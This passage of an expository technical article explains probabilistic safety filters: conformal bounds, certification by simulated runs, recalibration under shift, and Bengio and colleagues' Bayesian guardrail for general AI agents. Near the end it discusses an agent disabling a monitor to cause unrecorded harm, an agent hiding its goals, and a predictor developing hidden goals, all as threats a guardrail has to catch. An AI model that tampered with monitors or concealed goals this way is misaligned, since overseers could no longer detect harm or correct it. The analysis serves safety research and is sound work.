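Repeated errors can break the guarantee even in good weather. The proof allows the error rate to change at every step, but only within the interval. After a patch of glare causes one wrong reading, the next may have a 90% chance of being wrong, even though the camera is wrong only 10% of the time overall. Grouping continuous positions into a few states causes a similar problem. The taxiing model has only five values for the distance from the centre line, and the camera may be wrong much more often at some positions within a group than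 at others. An agent that spends most of its time at the positions with more errors will face a higher error rate than the labelled images showed.

None of the experiments tested this, because even the harmful error rates came from inside the intervals.

A designer can at least calculate how much drift a policy tolerates. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) search for the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps a policy's expected reward above a chosen level. In one example, a factory inspects parts, and two policies each accept about 1 in 100 faulty parts, one using a machine that is 99% accurate and the other using one that is about 90% accurate. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much more additional error.

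Tolerances vary widely between tasks. In a version of RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to examine, the observation probabilities can change by 14 percentage points before the policy loses 5% of its value. In Tiger, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, a change of 0.3 points has the same effect. The agent hears correctly 85% of the time. The designer would need about 50,000 labelled readings to estimate that rate to within 0.3 points at 95% confidence, and the rate would have to stay that constant in use.

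## Can test runs certify a filter without trusting its belief?

A belief envelope still relies on a model of how the system moves and on error rates staying within their intervals. A designer can instead run the system, measure how wrong its estimates are or how often harm occurs, and use those results to set the filter's margins. An overconfident belief then doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the belief's own measure of uncertainty. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one.

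### A bound from 19 flights

Suppose a drone makes 19 test flights in a hall where cameras record its true position. For each flight, the designer notes the largest error in the drone's position estimate, in centimetres:

4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 24, 31

If the next flight is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. With a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%, it is therefore no larger than the 18th error on the list, which is 24 centimetres. In general, with n test errors and an allowed miss rate α, the bound is the error at position

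k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

For 95% coverage, k is 19 and the bound is 31 centimetres. For 99%, k is 20, but the list has only 19 errors, so there is no finite bound. The designer would need at least 99 flights for 99% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

The flights are "like" each other in the required sense if they are exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the standard definition: random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ,

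(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n))

Independent flights under the same conditions are exchangeable. Flights that share an unknown fault, such as a crooked sensor, can be exchangeable too, as long as the next flight has the same fault. If the sensor wears out over the flights, they aren't exchangeable, because later errors tend to be larger. Successive errors within one flight usually aren't exchangeable either, so the designer records one number per flight.

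The 90% is an average over possible sets of test flights as well as over new flights, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. Coverage can be lower for a particular set. With 19 test flights, there is an 8% chance that the bound covers fewer than 80% of future flights. With 500 test flights and a 95% target, coverage will usually be between 93% and 97%.

### Why particles can't replace recorded errors

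For their belief barrier, Vahs and colleagues apply this rank argument to particles drawn from the belief instead of to recorded errors. They also use it to decide when a robot has located itself, by finding a ball around the estimated position that contains enough of the particles. If the belief is wrong, the true position isn't exchangeable with the particles, and the calculation doesn't show this.

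A drone might report a standard deviation of 5 centimetres but always be about 20 centimetres closer to the wall than it estimates. About 95% of its particles lie within 10 centimetres of the mean, so the particle method gives a bound of 10 centimetres. The true position is within that distance only about 2% of the time. Adding particles would make the bound more precise but would not correct it. Comparing the drone's estimates with camera measurements over many flights would give a bound of about 28 centimetres, because the measured errors include the bias.

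### Widening the obstacles

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, build a filter on recorded errors. It works as follows:

1. Find the largest estimation error in each test run and compute the conformal bound.
2. Add the most that the error can grow between two sampling times.
3. Widen every obstacle by the resulting radius.
4. Compute a value function that shows from which estimates the system can still avoid the widened obstacles.
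5. During operation, choose the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition on this function.

With the 24-centimetre bound, a drone 2 metres from a wall would treat the wall as if it were 1.76 metres away, minus a small allowance for growth between samples.

A control barrier-value function combines a barrier condition with a calculation of the worst that can happen later. Let ℓ be the distance from the estimated position to the nearest widened obstacle, negative inside it. The function is

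B(x̂, t) = min over disturbances of max over controls of min over later times s of e^(γ(s − t)) · ℓ(x̂(s), s)

If B is non-negative, some control keeps the estimate clear of the widened obstacles until the end of the run under any of the disturbances, which include the corrections that new readings make to the estimate. The constant γ lets the system approach obstacles faster while it is far from them. Because the calculation accounts for the limits on the controls, an allowed control exists wherever B is non-negative and smooth. Computing B on a grid becomes impractical for systems with many state variables.

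The theorem is that if the true state starts out safe, B is non-negative for the first estimate, and the filter always satisfies the barrier condition, then

Pr(the true state stays safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − α

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the estimation error stays within the calibrated radius at every sampling time. It then shows that when the error is within this radius, an estimate outside the widened obstacles means that the true position is outside the real ones. The proof works for any noise distribution, provided that the runs are exchangeable and that there are valid bounds on how fast the error can grow and how strongly readings can move the estimate.

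In the simulation, a vehicle had to pass between round obstacles in 5-second runs, with noisy readings of its position and no readings of its speed. Using 500 test runs and a 5% miss rate, Jahanshahi and Chen obtained a radius of 0.0742. They report that the vehicle stayed safe in more than 95% of runs but don't give the exact share.

The test runs drew disturbances at random from a range of ±0.1 in each direction, so most of their effect cancelled out. A steady push of 0.1 is within the same range, but the estimator never corrects its speed estimate. The error would pass the calibrated radius after about 0.7 seconds and reach about 0.55 by the end of the run. Calibrating on random gusts therefore gives no protection against a steady wind. (The paper also sets the error's growth rate between samples at 0.0146, although the disturbances alone can make it grow at 0.1. With samples every 0.02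 seconds, this leaves out a margin of less than 0.01.)

### Replacing one perceived state with several

A conformal shield applies the idea to a neural network that recognises states in camera images. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated wheeled robot as a stand-in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorts each image into one of 15 states, one for each combination of five distances from the line and three headings. The conformal version instead returns a set of states large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set.

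The underlying shield assumes perfect perception. It allows an action if the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps is at most λ, provided the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. Scarbro and colleagues prove that a robot with perfect perception then fails within n steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This holds if the robot never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, so it gives very little information about a long run.

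For the camera version, the goal is to guarantee that an allowed action meets the limit λ with probability at least 1 − α. The paper doesn't prove this, because the calibration images come from a robot without a shield, and a robot with one will visit a different mix of states. It suggests collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the calibration, but leaves this to future work, along with any guarantee for a whole run.

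In the experiment, a higher coverage rate led to fewer failures, but the robot got stuck more often. The conformal shield completed more runs than a shield using only the network's best guess at 95% coverage, but often completed fewer at 99% and 99.5%. A program calculated the probabilities of these outcomes from a table of how often the network returned each set in each true state. The calculation treats successive errors as independent, so it leaves out repeated errors such as those from glare.

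Average coverage can also hide poor coverage where it matters most. Suppose 10% of the calibration images come from near the edge of the taxiway. If the sets contain the true state for 99.5% of the other images but only 54.5% of the edge images, the average is 95%. The shield would then be least reliable where one wrong turn takes the robot off the taxiway. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can generally guarantee exact coverage for each case. A designer can calibrate each of the 15 states separately, but this takes more data. Scarbro and colleagues had about 825 calibration images, or 55 per state on average, and 99% coverage requires at least 99 images per state.

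### Certifying the whole filter

Instead of bounding the estimation error, a designer can simply count failures. Hu did this for the belief-space safety filter that infers whether a person crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Hu drew N independent starting points from the filter's learned safe set, each including a starting belief, and simulated a 10-second run from each. If k of the runs are unsafe and the numbers ε and β satisfy

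Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

then, with confidence 1 − β, the probability of an unsafe run is at most ε. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower. For example, 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

Hu ran 20,000 simulations against an opponent trained to cause accidents, and 438 were unsafe. The observed safety rate was 97.81%, and the certified rate was 97.34% at 99.999% confidence. The filter's inference failed in 475 runs, which included 338 of the 438 unsafe ones.

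Using the filter only from starting points with a larger safety value can increase the certified rate. Raising the minimum value from 0.1 to 0.7 brought the rate up to 98.7%, but also excluded starting points from which the filter would have worked.

Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether inference would work throughout the run. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starts and misclassified 0.92%. Among 20,000 new runs from starts it accepted, 107 were unsafe, which raised the certified rate to 99.21%. In 101 of those 107 runs, inference had failed and the classifier had not predicted it. Raising the threshold to certify the same rate would have meant rejecting far more starts.

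The higher figure doesn't cover the rejected starts. If the classifier's rejection rate also applies to the first 20,000 runs, the two failure counts imply that the filter fails in about 36% of the rejected cases. Hu suggests handing control to a human driver or switching to a more cautious filter in these cases, so the safety of the whole system depends on how well that fallback works.

The certificate doesn't require a correct belief or an accurate safety value, because any error in either adds to the failure count. It also avoids multiplying many small risks, since each test case is a whole run.

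### When the filter changes its own test data

A margin calculated from test runs changes how the system behaves, and the new behaviour may produce larger errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this is disastrous. A system on a line must keep x at zero or above. Its model has the controls the wrong way round:

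model: dx/dt = u; reality: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u

All the test runs use the constant command u = −0.3, which in reality moves the system away from zero, so every run is safe. With 90% coverage and runs of 2 seconds, the conformal bound on the model's error is 1.34. A barrier filter with this margin requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which would push x up under the model but pushes it down in reality. This stronger command also makes the model's error larger than in any test run. The bound held in 90% of test runs, but with the filter it never holds, and every run becomes unsafe.

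Jahanshahi and Chen avoid the mismatch by collecting their test runs with the filter on and recalibrating until the radius stops changing. Their example doesn't test this remedy, because the control there doesn't affect the estimation error.

Other road users can also react to a filter. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that had to cross paths without colliding. They calibrated the margins on runs that had none, then switched the margins on. They compared this with recalibrating over four rounds, either with the same motion predictor or with one retrained each round. A miss means a vehicle's true position was outside the predicted region, and a run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal in time without a collision.

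| | Calibrated once | Recalibrated | Recalibrated and retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles: successful runs | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles: successful runs | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the margins far too wide, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, it made the margins too narrow. The designer couldn't have predicted the direction of the error from the original test runs. Even with 40.4% misses, only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, since many misses happen when the vehicles are far apart. Recalibrating repeatedly isn't guaranteed to make the margins settle, either. With three vehicles and no retraining, they started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued past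 the fourth round.

### Methods that allow for change

A safer way to recalibrate is to add an allowance for the effect of the next change. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a car plans around a pedestrian whose behaviour depends on the car's. The 2026 paper uses the same approach for barrier filters, with the rule

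new margin ≥ measured bound + κ · |new margin − old margin|

where κ limits how much the error can grow when the margin changes. Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, the runs with that margin give a bound of 1 metre, and κ is 0.25. The new margin can then be 1.2 metres, because 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2. Each round keeps its own safety guarantee, so the designer doesn't have to wait for the margins to settle.

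κ is hard to find because it depends on how sharply the real system or the pedestrian can react, which the designer doesn't know exactly. The standard bound on κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, while the proof that the margins settle near a fixed value requires κ to be below 1/3. If a tiny change in the car's speed can make a pedestrian switch from waiting to walking, as it may, no finite κ is large enough.

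Adaptive conformal prediction, which Cao and Bansal use in their latent filter, does not assume exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run share of misses. With a 1% target, all ten misses in a run of 1,000 steps could occur in a row, just as the system passes an obstacle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) note that such methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

Weighted methods count a test case more heavily if such cases are more common in real use than in testing. For the delivery robot whose shortest route runs through two icy places, each icy test case would get a weight of 50. The designer has to know these weights, which are hard to estimate when a case consists of images or long trajectories. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the weights instead of estimating them, and restricts how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe. This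 limits how much the risk can rise, but it may rule out a much better policy.

Robust methods assume that test and real conditions differ by at most a set distance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this to traffic, where density and visibility can change. If the total variation distance is at most 3%, a bound with 98% coverage in the tests still has at least 95% coverage in deployment. The real distribution is unknown before deployment, so the 3% is an assumption, and allowing for a larger distance widens the margins.

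### One opponent in one simulator

Hu's count already includes the filter's effect on the simulated opponent, because the filter was on in every run. But the opponent's policy was fixed, and the certificate covers only that policy. Hu argues that a person less aggressive than the simulated opponent should cause no more failures, which is plausible for ordinary pedestrians. The argument doesn't cover someone who learns a new way to deceive the filter. In the earlier *Deception Game* tests, the filter's failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 36.4% depending on the opponent.

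The certificate also depends on how Hu chose the starting points. If most failures come from a few kinds of starting point, a car whose route often leads to them could fail in far more than 0.79% of runs.

Certifying a filter with simulated runs also assumes that any model the simulator shares with the filter is correct. Hu's runs test the belief's model of the person, because the trained opponent doesn't follow it, but they can't test the model of the car, which the simulation and the filter share. If a simulator also generates sensor errors from the belief's own sensor model, its runs can't reveal a mistake in that model, for the same reason that particles can't.

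Real runs avoid this problem, but certification takes many of them. Certifying 99.21% safety at Hu's confidence level would take about 1,450 real encounters without a failure, or about 380 at 95% confidence. A failure limit of 0.001%, like the one for the passenger aircraft planned by Ono and colleagues, would take about 300,000 flights without a failure, even at 95% confidence.

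## Can a belief over theories of the world guard a general AI agent?

Test runs certify a filter only for situations like those in the tests, and a general AI agent may face very different ones. If an agent writes software one day and orders laboratory supplies the next, no engineer can list all the states it might meet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter for such agents that treats the correct theory of the world as unknown. The filter keeps a belief over candidate theories and rejects an action if a bound on the action's probability of harm is too high.

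### The theory as part of the hidden state

A theory τ is a probabilistic model of everything the system might observe. It also gives each action a probability of harm. The true theory, τ*, generates the data, but nobody knows which theory it is. The filter, or guardrail, gives each theory a prior probability P(τ), which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior P(τ | data).

In POMDP terms, the theory is a part of the hidden state that never changes. Suppose the designer of the drone in the blocked-passage example doesn't know whether its camera errs 10% or 30% of the time. The hidden state then has four values, one for each combination of error rate and passage, and the usual belief update handles both unknowns. Most earlier filters assume one theory or let a few of its parameters vary. Here the theories can differ in everything, including how the world responds to an action and what counts as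 harm.

The believed risk is now an average over theories:

Σ P(τ | data) · P(harm | action, τ)

This average can be low even when the true theory predicts harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 2% and gives an action a 90% chance of harm, while all the others give it 0.1%. The average is 1.9%, so a filter with a 5% limit would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. The others can outvote that member, but the committee is safe if it always acts on the most pessimistic forecast. With enough theories, though, at least one will predict disaster from any given action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are still plausible given the data, and the proofs have to show that this doesn't leave out the true theory's prediction of harm.

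### The bound for independent data

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches one. For example, if the camera errs 10% of the time and the rival theory puts the rate at 30%, each reading with a known correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by about 1.12 on average (the geometric mean). Even if the rival starts out 1,000 times as likely, about 60 such readings are enough to make the two theories equally likely.

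For each action, the guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, P(τ | data) · P(harm | action, τ). The theorem is that after some number N of observations,

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ P(harm | action, τ̃)

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Another theory can then have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it gives a higher probability of harm.

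The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and the data don't show whether the system has reached it. Before that point, the rule can be less cautious than the average. If the other 98% of the belief in the example belongs to a single theory that predicts a 4% risk, that theory has the larger product (0.039 against 0.018). The guardrail then uses 4% and allows the action, although the average risk is 5.7%.

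### The bound for dependent data

An agent's actions depend on what it has already seen, so its observations aren't independent. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach one, for instance if another theory differs from it only about an action the agent never takes. Bengio and colleagues prove that this probability is still unlikely to fall very far.

The proof follows W = 1/P(τ* | data). Suppose the true theory gives the reading "clear" a probability of 90%, its only rival gives it 50%, and both start with a probability of 50%, so that W = 2. After "clear", the posterior of τ* is 0.45/0.70 and W is 1.56. After "blocked", the posterior is 0.05/0.30 and W is 6. On average, W is 0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 6 = 2, exactly as before. In general, the average of W never rises, and by Ville's inequality such a quantity reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most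 δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

P(τ* | data) ≥ δ · P(τ*) at all times

This leads to two bounds. The weaker one is

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | data) · P(harm | action, τ) / (δ · P(τ*))

If the prior of the true theory is 1% and δ is 5%, dividing by their product multiplies each theory's posterior-weighted harm probability by 2,000. A theory with half the posterior and a harm probability of 0.1% then brings the bound to 100%, which is useless.

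The stronger bound ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ max over the kept theories of P(harm | action, τ)

The true theory is among those kept because its posterior stays above α and the combined posterior is never more than one. Like the belief envelope, this is worst-case reasoning over a set of theories, but here which theories stay in the set depends on the data. With the same numbers, α must be below 0.0005. If the leading theory has a posterior of 10%, the set can then contain up to about 4,600 theories.

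### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option has ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add a point to the reward, and random noise shifts each reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of the best option, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. The agent therefore has an incentive to choose dangerous options.

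Over 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail given the true theory allowed almost no deaths under a strict limit, but many when the limit was a 10% risk per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times dies in 93% of games. The guardrail based on the stronger bound depended heavily on α. With α close to one, it rarely rejected an action and the agent often died. With α close to zero, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average.

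The theorem guarantees little at the more permissive settings. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. In a separate test with large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

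### Is the true theory among those considered?

Both results require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can happen when it doesn't. If the guardrail includes only the theories "60% heads" and "40% heads", it gives the first a probability of 98% after ten more heads than tails. Later tosses will raise the second to 98%, and the guardrail will keep switching between them forever. With independent data, the posterior generally moves to the theories that fit the observations best, which may be bad at predicting harm.

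More data can make such an error worse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested a certificate for three components that each work 60% of the time. The certificate gives a lower limit on the probability that all three work, using a Gaussian model of how their failures are related. When the model was right, the limit held in 94% to 96% of repetitions. When the failures followed a different pattern, chosen so that the model's fit wouldn't reveal it, the limit held in 36% of repetitions with 250 missions but only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the margin around a wrong value.

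*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft on an online forum, argues that the bound is circular. Checking that the true theory is included requires showing that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The draft adds that no approximate version of the bound holds if the true theory is missing.

The second point is slightly too strong. Suppose the set contains an approximate theory that always gives the next observation at least 99% of the probability the true theory gives it. The same proof then shows that the approximate theory's posterior is at least δ · 0.99ᵗ times its prior after t observations. But 0.99ᵗ is 0.37 after 100 observations and 0.00004 after 1,000, so this guarantee soon becomes too weak to use. The approximate theory would also have to predict harm correctly.

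A good reply to the circularity objection is that a designer can include the true theory without identifying it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow theories of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or code, and give shorter ones a higher prior. They argue that every known scientific model could be expressed this way. But combined with the 2024 bound, this approach leads to extreme caution.

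If a theory that takes K bits to write down has a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ, then α has to be smaller than that. An altered version of the true theory could add a clause saying that one particular untried action causes a catastrophe. This version fits all past data equally well, so no amount of data lowers its posterior relative to the original. Even when the true theory has nearly all the posterior, the guardrail keeps every altered version whose clause takes up to about K bits. A correct theory of the world would be very long and a clause about one action is short, so the guardrail could block almost any new action.

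Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. A demonstration rules out the theories that predicted harm from that action on that occasion, but not those that predict harm from the next attempt. A designer can also raise α, but this gives up the guarantee. Another open problem is to find bounds that need only partial theories, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

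### Computing the belief and defining harm

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. For a general agent, a neural network would have to estimate it, and Bengio and colleagues write that finding the set of kept theories is much harder than estimating the posterior. If the estimate wrongly puts the true theory below the cut-off, the bound no longer holds. The agent may also learn which actions are more dangerous than the network estimates.

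*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models give consistent probabilities. Each of seven models estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate queries, the model estimated the probabilities of the possible hidden causes and of the event given each cause, which should combine to the same number. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined estimates differed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. The models had no special training for this task.

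Consistent answers can still be wrong. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the truth about four times as much as they differed from its own combined answers. Within each model, though, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat a large inconsistency as a warning sign. The test used only probabilities between 10% and 90%, while a guardrail mostly has to assess much rarer events.

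Each theory must also define harm, and the bound covers only harm as the true theory defines it. If a designer describes harm in ordinary language, different theories can contain different readings of it, and the guardrail can use the strictest plausible one. But observations may not show which reading is right. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself, and another predicts only whether a monitoring system records harm. As long as the monitor works, both fit the data equally well. If the agent disables the monitor and causes unrecorded harm, the data will fit the wrong theory better. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the agent tries to tamper with the monitor, so it can block the first attempt, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

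### From the bound to a trained predictor

In 2025, the guardrail became part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using this system to check an agent during training and before each action. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with Bengio as scientific director, is developing the system. LawZero first aims to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

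The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses a different danger, that the trained predictor develops hidden goals. The predictor learns to approximate the posterior from data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by too much compared with staying silent. This estimate uses the posterior average instead of a cautious theory, so other theories can again outweigh the true one.

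The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit, even with the guardrail on:

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

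According to the paper, the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example is weak evidence without it. A single flaw, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, R would be at least 0.1%. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors hardly affect the training loss. Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

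The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound concerned harm under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. A limit on each answer, like a limit on each step, doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, so they also have to assume that the guardrail would keep a whole deployment safe if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

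### Is a guardrail the right place for the model?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the agent it checks, which makes it unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One practical answer, from the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, is that companies may deploy powerful agents whether or not this is wise. If they do, an extra check is useful even without a guarantee.

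*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests checking safety before a system runs. An AI would design the system and write a proof that it is safe, and ordinary software would verify the proof. This removes the need to trust a neural network's judgement at every action, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the paper notes that any such proof also depends on a world model. The software can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model is correct.
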